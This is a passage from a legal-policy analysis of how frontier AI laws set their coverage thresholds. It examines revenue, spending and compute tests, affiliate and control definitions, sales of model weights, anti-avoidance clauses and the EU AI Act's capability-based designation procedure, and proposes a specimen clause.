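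The sponsors have given a general aim that explains why the bill has a third tier, but no reason for choosing 36 months or $10 billion. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte says the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. King connects the rewrite with criticism of the June draft, particularly its limits on state law, which more than 200 state legislators opposed in a letter. He says the sponsors cut the package down to frontier safety and reserved the most intensive scrutiny for the largest developers.

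The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". This suggests that the drafters saw spending as the main test and revenue as an additional minimum. They may have preferred spending because it can show that a laboratory is building a powerful model before it has anything to sell, but the summary doesn't give that reason.

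### Anthropic's framework and the Senate talks

Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, as Baker Botts describes it, a developer meets the financial threshold if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The spending test covers heavily funded laboratories that have no sales. The revenue test counts only revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales don't bring it under the framework.

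But AI revenue is harder to measure than total revenue. Suppose a software company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $30 a month for an office package that includes an AI assistant. Its revenue from the package is $3.6 billion a year. If it attributes 10% of that to AI, its AI revenue is $360 million and it fails the revenue test. If it attributes 15%, its AI revenue is $540 million and it passes. A drafter who chooses AI revenue would need a rule for dividing the price of such packages.

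Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill as early as the following week. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the negotiators were still debating its contents on September 15. The proposals included requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and allowing government auditors to test their products. Neither report gives a revenue or spending threshold to compare with the House bill's.

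### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some scholars would make company spending the main trigger for frontier regulation, not just a way to divide developers into tiers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that apply based on a company's characteristics rather than a model's properties or uses. Dean Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

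They first argue that training compute is a weak measure of risk. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved by reasoning for longer about each question, along with a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think the smaller model was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Any law that relies on training compute must also specify how to count compute used for synthetic data, failed runs and later training, and developers can adjust their methods to stay just under the threshold.

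Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many serious risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous together but not separately. They compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can focus on individual products because a drug does not usually change after it leaves the factory.

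One argument against regulating uses instead of models is that it would affect too many ordinary businesses. For example, under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small firm might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets regulators use their limited time on the few companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can understand a budget more easily than a training method. Dollar thresholds still become outdated as competition raises budgets and better algorithms lower the cost of a given ability.

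The sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending addresses the delay in California's test. A company that spent $0.2 billion in 2027 and plans to spend $3 billion in 2028 is covered from the start of 2028. The federal bill's spending test would not cover it until May 1, even if it already had enough revenue.

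The first half of the clause measures spending by calendar year, so a company could spend $0.9 billion in the second half of 2027 and another $0.9 billion in the first half of 2028 without exceeding $1 billion in either year, if it spent nothing else in those years. A rolling 12-month period would count the full $1.8 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the clause only as an illustration and say that a legislature could change the amount or add other tests.

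A separate draft statute by Ball applies a rolling average to the number of people who use a developer's AI system. It sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over the preceding 12 months. A new service that attracted 60 million US users in its first month and kept them would reach the threshold after five months.

| Text | Revenue | AI spending | Period | Tests required |
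|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, large tier | Over $500 million | None | Preceding calendar year | Revenue |
| June draft, frontier developer | Over $50 million | None | Prior calendar year | Revenue |
| June draft, large tier | Over $500 million | None | Prior calendar year | Revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months | Both |
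| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months | Both |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million, from AI only | Over $1 billion, on research | One year | Either |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | None | Over $1 billion | Prior calendar year, or planned for the current one | Spending |
| Michigan's HB 4668 | None | At least $100 million, on compute for foundation models | Preceding 12 months | Spending |

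The next table shows how the main tests apply to four companies that have each trained a frontier model, assuming that each model is large enough to fall under Anthropic's framework and that the supermarket chain sells no AI.

| Company | California | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue, spending $4 billion a year | Light tier | Outside | Light tier | Applies | Applies |
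| Laboratory from the worked example, August 2028 | Light tier | Outside | Large | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| AI company with $600 million of revenue and $0.8 billion of spending a year | Large | Large | Large | Applies | Does not apply |
| Supermarket chain with $20 billion of revenue and $0.1 billion of AI spending a year | Large | Large | Light tier | Does not apply | Does not apply |

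The FRONTIER Act uses the spending test but not the rest of the entity-based approach. A company must still train a model with more than 10^26 operations before its spending matters, and even then its framework has to cover only its frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer duties that apply across the whole company, such as regular reports on new dangerous abilities in any model it trains, stores or offers. A company-wide duty would cover the student model in the earlier distillation example, which needed no transparency report because its own training used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law with a compute trigger and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

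### How much discretion the accounts allow

Companies might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting their research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already disregard such arrangements, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. Their reply is reasonable for costs split among entities, but it does not address how a single company classifies its own costs.

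Companies usually spread the cost of equipment over several years in their accounts. A $3 billion data center, for example, might appear as an expense of $600 million a year for five years. The federal bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" regardless of how the company reports them, so spreading the cost does not reduce the total.

The company still has to decide how much of the data center is "attributable to" AI development. The bill's list of activities includes training, security and evaluation but not answering customers' requests. If the company attributes 30% of the data center to development, $0.9 billion counts and the company may stay below $1 billion. If it attributes 40%, $1.2 billion counts. Records of how the company used the chips would help, but it may have to estimate the share before it has used them. It is also unclear how to value computing that a laboratory receives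 from an investor in exchange for shares.

In other respects, a broad spending test leaves less room for argument than a compute count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that counting only a model's end-to-end training would let developers omit large parts of their development work. The federal definition counts failed runs and small experiments as development. In the earlier example, where a developer trains ten versions from scratch and discards nine, all ten would count toward spending, for a total of about $278 million.

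### Large companies with little AI, and small ones with dangerous models

The broad definition covers spending on artificial intelligence of any kind, which causes trouble for companies with several unrelated businesses. Suppose a carmaker spends $2 billion on driverless cars over three years and $150 million on one frontier model. Its total AI spending puts it in the federal bill's large tier, even though the driving software is unrelated to the regulated model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition counts only work toward general-purpose models, which leaves $150 million. The federal bill could use the same limit, but companies would then have to divide the cost of researchers and chips used for both kinds of work.

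A spending test set high enough to exclude such companies will also exclude small developers with dangerous models. Training a distilled student for about $28 million would not bring its developer near any of the spending thresholds above. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this objection perhaps more concerning than the one about accounting. They concede that regulating the largest companies might not be enough if dangerous abilities became cheap and widespread, but they think it would still be necessary because the newest systems would have risks of their own.

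They suggest that a separate company-based law might work for dangerous systems behind the frontier while only a manageable number of firms can build them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure resistant to attack. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer for how to regulate the rest.

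## Catching affiliates, shell companies and transfers

The revenue and spending tests combine a developer's figures with those of its affiliates, so a company's tier depends partly on who owns it. A company that wants lighter duties might therefore change its structure rather than its revenue or spending, by having a new subsidiary train the model or by selling the finished model.

Each clause can be tested on one hypothetical group of companies. The parent earns $2 billion a year and has never trained a frontier model. In January 2027 it sets up two wholly owned subsidiaries. Trainco, which has no revenue, trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Chipco buys $600 million of chips and rents them to Trainco for $200 million a year. Trainco spends another $150 million a year on staff and data. In 2030 it sells the model's weights (its trained parameters) to an unaffiliated company.

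### What the control test adds up

The three state laws define an affiliate in the same words, which cover control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries." The parent controls Trainco directly because it holds the shares itself. If it put five holding companies in between, it would control Trainco indirectly and would still be an affiliate. Chipco is also an affiliate of Trainco, because the parent controls both. The combined revenue of Trainco, Chipco and the parent is at least $2 billion, so Trainco belongs in the large tier in all three states.

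The laws don't specify whether sales within a group count. That makes no difference at $2 billion, but it could for a smaller group that earns $400 million from customers and has one subsidiary that charges another $150 million for chips. Adding up each company's revenue gives $550 million, which is over the states' threshold. The group's consolidated accounts leave out internal sales, so they show $400 million. The word "collectively" in the state definitions favors the consolidated figure. The federal FRONTIER Act has a similar problem with spending, because a regulator could count both Chipco's purchase of the chips and Trainco's rent for them.

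The California definition also leaves unclear when a company must have been an affiliate to count. Suppose the parent gives all of Trainco's shares to its many shareholders on December 30, 2028, so that nobody controls Trainco afterwards. If only current affiliates count, Trainco drops into the light tier that day. If everyone who was an affiliate during the preceding year counts, it stays large through 2029. The definition, as published by Counsel Stack, covers a developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had" the revenue, which fits either reading. A drafter could settle the point by including any person that was an affiliate at any time during the period.

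A larger gap is that the state laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose Trainco stops training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and hands the model to Chipco, which adds 6 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the 10^26 threshold, but on the better reading of California's definition neither subsidiary is a frontier developer, because neither has used 10^26 FLOP itself. The parent's $2 billion in revenue doesn't change this, since the revenue test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer. Two unaffiliated firms could split a run in the same way, but they would have to trust each other.

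### The subsidiary as nominal developer

Counting the parent's revenue puts Trainco in the large tier without giving the parent any duties. Trainco must write the framework, report incidents and pay any penalty. After selling the weights, it could pass the money to the parent and have nothing left to pay a penalty, although a state might recover the money under general fraudulent-transfer law.

Staff protections have the same weakness. The Illinois General Assembly's text forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. If the parent employs the safety researchers and lends them to Trainco, the parent can argue that the ban applies only to Trainco. The researchers would then depend on the state's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves in place.

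A regulator's best reply is that the parent did the training. If the parent's engineers designed the run, started it and chose the final version, while Trainco only signed contracts, the parent has trained a frontier model in the ordinary sense. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about who pays to clean up a chemical plant. It held that a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary, but is liable if the parent itself operated the plant. It also held that courts should presume that someone who manages both companies is acting for the subsidiary when doing its business. That presumption would help a parent whose executives also run Trainco.

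### Control without a majority

None of the four American texts defines "control". The lack of a definition matters much more for a laboratory that relies on a few large investors and a cloud company than for a wholly owned subsidiary.

Other American laws contain three well-known tests for control. Under the merger-filing rules, control of a corporation means holding half or more of the votes or having a contractual right to name half or more of the directors. Under securities regulations, it means having the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. Under banking law, holding 25% of any class of voting shares is enough.

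| Outside company's relationship with the laboratory | Merger-filing test | Securities test | Banking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 30% of the votes, with no special rights | No control | Probably no control if the other owners can outvote it | Control |
| Owns 49% and appoints three of five directors | Control | Control | Control |
| Owns no shares but supplies all the chips | No control | Control only if the contract lets it direct management | Presumed not to control |

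The securities test is the most likely choice for the state laws. Their definition of an affiliate closely follows the one in securities regulations, and California's Corporations Code defines control in much the same way for its own purposes. Under that test, an ordinary minority investor does not count as an affiliate, and neither does a cloud company that rents out chips at a market price, even if the laboratory could not survive without it. The cloud company would count if its contract let it approve the laboratory's budget and choose its chief executive.

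The banking test would have awkward effects here. If an investment fund owned 30% of each of five competing laboratories, all five would be under common control and therefore affiliates of one another. Each would have to add its competitors' revenue to its own, although it has no access to their money or accounts.

### The FRONTIER Act's missing subsidiary

The federal bill's definition of an affiliate doesn't mention direct control, a fault that the state laws avoid. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of July 22, 2026, an affiliate is an entity that controls another entity "through an intermediary", or that is controlled by it or under common control with it through "such intermediary". The usual wording covers a company that controls another "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and the drafters seem to have left out the first half by mistake.

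On a literal reading, the parent isn't Trainco's affiliate because it owns the shares directly. Trainco's own AI spending over 36 months is $1.05 billion, enough to meet the spending test for the federal large tier, but it has no revenue, so it stays in the light tier. If the parent held the shares through a holding company, the parent's $6 billion of revenue over the same period would count and Trainco would be in the large tier.

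The literal reading is less clear for Chipco, because the parent is arguably the intermediary that puts the two sister companies under common control. In that case, Chipco is an affiliate even though the parent isn't, and Chipco's $600 million of rent would put Trainco above the $50 million revenue test if internal sales count. The literal reading is also hard to apply to a founder who personally owns two companies, since there may be no intermediary between them.

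There are good grounds for reading direct control into the definition. The tiers measure developers and affiliates "collectively", which would make little sense if the definition left out the most common kind of affiliate. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the higher tiers as measured with affiliates and mentions no exception for direct subsidiaries. Having one fewer holding company also seems a poor reason for the parent's group to have lighter duties. The literal reading would also weaken the bill's emergency orders, which bind a developer's affiliates, because a direct parent could argue that an order against Trainco did not bind it as an affiliate.

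On the other hand, the bill uses the word "means", and courts normally follow an explicit definition even when it is odd. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court applied a statute's definition of "whistleblower" as written and rejected a regulator's broader one. A court would probably still include direct subsidiaries here, because the literal result is so hard to explain. Until a court decided, though, Trainco would have a serious argument that it belongs in the light tier.

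Drafters can correct errors before a bill's official printing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the introduced version as the latest, so a company that plans to rely on the definition should check the official printing of that version.

### Groups that act in concert

New York and Illinois have a second way to group companies. Both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and a frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model. If Trainco and Chipco divide the run under the parent's direction, the three companies can count as one person who used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Unlike the affiliate definition, this phrase combines the companies' compute. It can also make the parent part of the developer, which in Illinois would extend the ban on retaliation to the parent.

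It can also change the tier of companies with no common owner. If two firms that each have $300 million of revenue agree to train a model together, their group arguably has $600 million and is a large frontier developer, although neither firm would be one alone.

Neither state defines "acting in concert". In takeover law the phrase usually requires an agreement or shared plan, and parallel conduct isn't enough. A company that publishes open weights is not acting in concert with a stranger who fine-tunes them a year later. A chip supplier that knows what its customer is doing probably isn't either, but a cloud company that helps design a training run and takes a share of the model's income might be. The laws also leave open which member of a group must file reports and whether each member is liable for the full penalty.

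SB 53 has no equivalent. Its definitions use the word "person" without defining it, although the vetoed SB 1047 had defined it to include groups acting in concert. SB 53's main provisions are in California's Business and Professions Code, where other chapters define the word for their own purposes. The unfair competition chapter's definition, for example, covers associations and "other organizations of persons" but applies only within that chapter.

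California has partial substitutes for an express definition. Under its codes, singular words include the plural, so a regulator could argue that "a person" who has trained a frontier model may be two persons. Under its partnership statute, people who co-own and run a business for profit form a partnership, even if they never meant to. A partnership is a legal person and could be the developer. Neither rule clearly fits two subsidiaries that follow a parent's instructions without co-owning anything, so an express definition would be safer.

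### Selling the weights

When Trainco sells its weights, the buyer acquires a frontier model without having trained one. California, New York, Illinois and the federal bill all define a frontier developer by training, so the buyer has no duties under any of them. It can release the model without a transparency report. If thieves steal the weights from the buyer and injure people, the buyer doesn't have to report the theft or the injuries, and Trainco can argue that the model is no longer one of "its" frontier models.

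If a buyer takes all of Trainco's shares instead of its weights, Trainco is still the company that trained the model, and the buyer becomes its affiliate. In an ordinary asset sale, the buyer does not take over the seller's liabilities. California's Supreme Court listed four exceptions in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), including when the buyer is merely the seller under another name and when the sale is meant to escape debts. Those exceptions help to collect a penalty Trainco already owes, but they don't clearly make an honest buyer a person who "has trained" a model.

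Under the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer from then on. The recipient's size did not matter, so a firm with five employees that bought Trainco's model on those terms would have taken on all of Trainco's duties.

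The rule was easy to avoid because it applied only if the seller kept no rights at all. If Trainco sold every right except permission to use the model in its own offices, the buyer would not have become the developer. It was also unclear whether Trainco would have stopped being a developer after a complete sale, since it had trained the model and spent the money, and so would still have met the general definition.

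The definition that contained the transfer rule also said that accredited colleges and universities were not large developers to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. If the parent had paid a university to train the model as a research project and then received all the rights to it, the university would have been exempt, but the transfer rule would have made the parent the large developer.

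The New York State Legislature's replacement text keeps an exemption for universities in the state but drops the transfer rule, so the parent can now argue that it trained nothing and that the university is exempt. The state could reply that the two acted in concert, or that training a product for a customer isn't academic research. A separate exemption for Empire AI, a research computing consortium in New York, isn't limited to academic research.

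The federal bill covers transfers only in its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer's affiliates, its successors and assigns (those who take over its rights), and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. A violation could cost $10 million a day.

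These provisions work well if Trainco sells the weights after receiving an order, but less well if it sells first, because the Secretary may restrict only "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or use, and the buyer isn't a frontier developer. The Secretary would have to address the order to Trainco, which no longer has the model, and argue that the order binds the buyer as an assign.

The bill also treats the buyer inconsistently. Its provision on state laws counts an entity that merely owns a model as a developer, so the limits on new state obligations would protect the buyer even though the bill's own duties would not apply to it. Adding owners of frontier models to the federal definition of a frontier developer would fix this, but the definition would then need an exception for people who download published weights.

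The European Commission's 2025 guidelines cover one kind of transfer. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, but another company builds the model into its own system and sells that system in the EU, the second company counts as the model's provider. This prevents the two companies from each claiming that the other is responsible.

### Disclosing the owners

New York, Illinois and the federal bill require large frontier developers to disclose their owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. A beneficial owner is someone who has the real benefit of the shares, even if they are registered in another name. A publicly traded group must name only owners of 50% or more.

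The five-year history helps the regulator detect sham sales. If the parent sold Trainco to a friend and secretly kept control, Trainco's next statement would name the parent as a former owner, and the regulator would know whom to investigate. But only large frontier developers file statements. If the sale moved Trainco into the light tier, Trainco would not file one, and the regulator would not receive the information it needed to question the sale.

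The 50% figure for public groups is also high compared with the securities test of control. If a public laboratory's other shareholders are small and scattered, a shareholder with 40% may choose most of the board without appearing in the statement.

New York and Illinois require an updated statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, as well as every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Trainco would have to update its statement after selling its weights if it was still large and still worked on a frontier model in the state. The unaffiliated buyer would not have to file.

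Both states penalize "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, but this clause probably doesn't cover the buyer. Neither state defines "large frontier model", and the clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", which only a large frontier developer must make. The drafters probably meant a frontier model of a large frontier developer. If they meant to include buyers, they need to write a separate duty.

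### General anti-avoidance clauses

None of the enacted frontier AI laws has a general anti-avoidance clause, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. The EU AI Act's recitals mention circumvention when they explain why the Act covers some foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in Europe, but the Act has no general rule for disregarding artificial arrangements.

SB 1047 came closest. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and that structure frustrated the recovery of penalties or other remedies. This would have helped to collect a fine from the parent after Trainco had given away its money. It would not have counted Chipco's compute toward Trainco's total, because it dealt with remedies and did not change the definition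 of a developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answered worries about split companies by noting that courts and regulators can already disregard such arrangements. European courts have a general principle for doing so. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported starch products to Switzerland, collected a European export payment and brought the goods straight back. The Court of Justice held that an authority may refuse a benefit if a company artificially met the formal conditions in order to obtain the benefit and the rule's purpose was not achieved. American courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner if the owner uses the company to commit fraud or treats it as a personal account, but they presume that a subsidiary is separate. They also have less reason to rewrite a definition that lists what counts. Relying on courts is therefore riskier in the United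 States than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

Three rules from other fields show what an express clause could do.

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids companies from splitting their platform services to stay under the Act's thresholds, one of which is 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a marketplace with 60 million users divides itself into two with 30 million each, the Commission can still designate the company as a gatekeeper, which subjects it to the Act's duties. The Commission can do this because it decides which companies are gatekeepers. The American frontier laws apply automatically, so no official is responsible for designating a company like Trainco.

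The American merger-filing rule, 16 CFR 801.90, fits them better. Companies must notify the government before certain large mergers. If they use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding" that duty, the rule disregards it and applies the law to the substance of what they did. The companies must judge this themselves before closing the deal.

The rule addresses structures like the one used in the 2016 sale of Toshiba's medical business. Canon paid about $6 billion for the business, while a specially created company bought the voting shares for a nominal price and held them until competition authorities had approved Canon's takeover. The U.S. government alleged in 2019 that the structure was a scheme to avoid notifying it in time, and Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each to settle. A parent could try something similar by selling Trainco's voting shares to a friendly company for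 a few hundred dollars, while still paying all the costs and keeping an option to take the shares back.

Export controls use a fixed ownership threshold instead of a purpose test. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed owners. The rule adds stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. *H.R. 4530* (2025), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from that July, had proposed a similar test by statute. The department suspended its rule from November 10, 2025, after a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the department extended it.

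The 50% rule is easy to apply if a company knows its owners, and it covers groups of minority owners without requiring anyone to determine who controls whom. But a parent can avoid it by keeping 49% of Trainco and giving 51% to a trust that always votes as the parent wishes. A purpose test could cover that trust, but purpose would be harder to prove because the best evidence is usually in private emails.

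### A specimen clause

A drafter could combine these approaches in five sentences or so for each problem, but most of the work needs only a short clause such as this:

1. A person's revenue, AI spending and compute used on a model include those of every affiliate it has, or had during the period measured, with each amount counted once.
2. Control means the power, direct or indirect, alone or by agreement with others, to direct a person's management or policies. Half or more of the votes creates a rebuttable presumption of control.
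3. A person who obtains an unpublished frontier model with the right to offer it to others has a frontier developer's duties for that copy, unless the original developer files a statement accepting them.
4. If several persons have the same duty for a model, one may perform it for all of them, but each remains liable.
5. An arrangement has no effect under this Act if avoiding the Act was a main purpose of it and it makes no substantial difference to who directs, pays for or benefits from the work.

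Under the first paragraph, the parent, Trainco and Chipco each count the full 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, however they divide the run, and the parent's revenue. All three are large frontier developers, but under the fourth paragraph they can publish a single framework. If the parent gives away Trainco's shares in December 2028, its revenue still counts through 2029.

If the parent keeps 49% and a friendly trust holds the rest, the second paragraph applies once the regulator can prove that the trust follows the parent's orders. Without that proof, the regulator could still disregard the trust under the fifth paragraph by showing that the parent wanted to avoid the Act, still pays for the work and takes the profits.

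The third paragraph gives the buyer of the weights a developer's duties. It doesn't cover people who download published models or a bank that runs a private copy only for its own staff. A cloud company that hosts a laboratory's model for customers can avoid the duties if the laboratory files a statement accepting them. Trainco could file such a statement and then dissolve, so the statement should lapse if the original developer stops existing or can't do what it promised.

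A real sale to a small company would still reduce the duties. If the buyer has $20 million of revenue and no large affiliates, it is in the light tier, so nobody has to keep a framework for a model that needed one the day before the sale. The fifth paragraph doesn't apply, because the sale changes who pays and who benefits. New York's first transfer rule would have made the buyer a large developer. A legislature could take a milder approach by keeping the seller's tier attached to the model for a year.

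A genuine joint venture is harder to classify. Suppose three manufacturers, each with $400 million of revenue, set up a company together to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP because none can afford it alone. Each owns a third, and all three must agree on every important decision. In California the venture is probably in the light tier, since no manufacturer controls it alone and it has no revenue of its own. Under the specimen clause, the three control it by agreement, so their combined $1.2 billion counts and the venture is large. The fifth paragraph has no effect, because the venture shares real costs.

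The larger tier is defensible because the manufacturers behind the project together have $1.2 billion in revenue. They do not become affiliates of one another, so one that later trains its own model won't have to add the other two's revenue. But the first paragraph makes each of them a frontier developer, and under "has trained" each would keep that status after selling its share.

A legislature that found this too harsh could count each owner's revenue only in proportion to its stake in the venture. With three equal owners earning $400 million each, the counted total would be $400 million, and the venture would return to the light tier. This method would have to exclude cases where one owner has control. Otherwise, the parent could keep 20% of Trainco, run it by contract and count only $400 million of its own $2 billion in revenue.

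Start-up investors also need an express exception. Their agreements often let them veto a sale of the company or an issue of new shares. Those vetoes protect their money without letting them run the laboratory, but "by agreement with others" is broad enough for a regulator to argue that they do. Adding a sentence that excludes rights that only protect the value of an investment would keep a venture fund's other companies out of the calculation.

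## Capability tests and the power to move the line

Better rules on affiliates can't cover an independent company whose model matches the leading ones but took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train. To cover that company, a law needs either a test of what the model can do or an official with the power to lower the threshold. The EU AI Act has both, while SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act have neither.

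### The European procedure

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of such capabilities. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but the developer can try to prove otherwise, and a model trained with less may also have them.

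In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects a developer to estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission of the figure and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring the total, even after release. For example, a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later plans another 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would have to notify the Commission once it knew the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

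The developer can send arguments against the classification with its notification, but it has the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so the presumption should be easier to rebut at 1.2 × 10^25 than at 2 × 10^26.

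Safeguards don't help a developer's rebuttal. If a developer argues that its model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests, the Commission will treat the refusals as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. This is sensible because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove refusals.

The developer must comply with the systemic-risk duties while it waits for an answer. *Article 52*, the European Commission's official copy of the procedure, sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

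The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, but only if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a distilled model with a total of only 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

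The distilled model's position before designation is unclear. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, the guidelines require developers to notify it only about models that cross the compute threshold and large modifications of models that already have high-impact capabilities. The distilled model's developer could therefore have every systemic-risk duty except the duty to notify the Commission. With no official benchmark, it could also reasonably say that it didn't know the model qualified. In practice, the Commission would probably have to designate such a model before it could enforce the duties.

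The Commission has had little time to use these powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement and reports that the 60-member scientific panel had recently met for the first time. No official record of a designation or an accepted rebuttal has been found, nor has the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish. An unofficial claim that the Commission named three models in May 2026 is unconfirmed.

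### What a capability test catches and misses

A capability test can cover a model however it became capable, whether through a huge training run, a strong teacher model or a better algorithm. It also makes disputes over how to count the compute used for synthetic data and discarded versions less important.

The main drawback of a capability test is that its result comes late, because there is no finished model to test until training ends. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a law could still regulate the model's release. But duties that matter during training, such as protecting an unfinished model from theft, would start too late. Developers can forecast a model's results from smaller runs, and the Commission accepts such forecasts in a rebuttal. However, forecasts are least reliable for companies using new training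 methods, and those companies are among the most important for a capability test to catch.

The European comparison also moves as other models improve. The Commission says that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level, and it compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Suppose a leading model in 2026 can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and in 2028 a start-up trains an equally capable model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the leading models are far ahead by then, the start-up could argue that its model does not match them and leave the systemic-risk class, even though the model would be as useful to a weapon maker as the 2026 model.

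Designation might not solve this, because it also depends on equivalence to the most advanced models. However, the Commission could rely on the model's impact if it had many users. A moving standard has some justification in cybersecurity, where defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older one could exploit. The justification is weaker for biological weapons, because defenses such as vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute.

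California's legislature considered a fixed comparison in SB 1047. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model above that threshold "in 2024". The start-up's 2028 model would probably have met this test, however far the leading models had advanced.

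The clause would have required a regulator to compare new models with a 2024 model that exceeded 10^26 FLOP. According to Maldonado, the first model to exceed that threshold was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, so the regulator would have had to estimate how well such a 2024 model would have performed.

The state assembly later replaced the capability clause, which would have added efficient models below the compute threshold, with the $100 million minimum for training costs. The minimum would have excluded models above the threshold that were cheap to train.

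Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 5% chance of completing each task on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the model will complete about 5% of the tasks with one attempt at each, 40% with ten and 51% with fourteen. The law would therefore cover the model if the tester allowed fourteen attempts per task, but not if the tester allowed only ten. Giving the model better tools, giving it more time or fine-tuning it to stop refusing can also change the result.

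A developer that doesn't want the law to cover its model has a reason to test lightly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 addressed part of this problem by defining dual-use foundation models to include those that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks well, even if the developer had added safeguards. The order did not specify how thorough testing should be.

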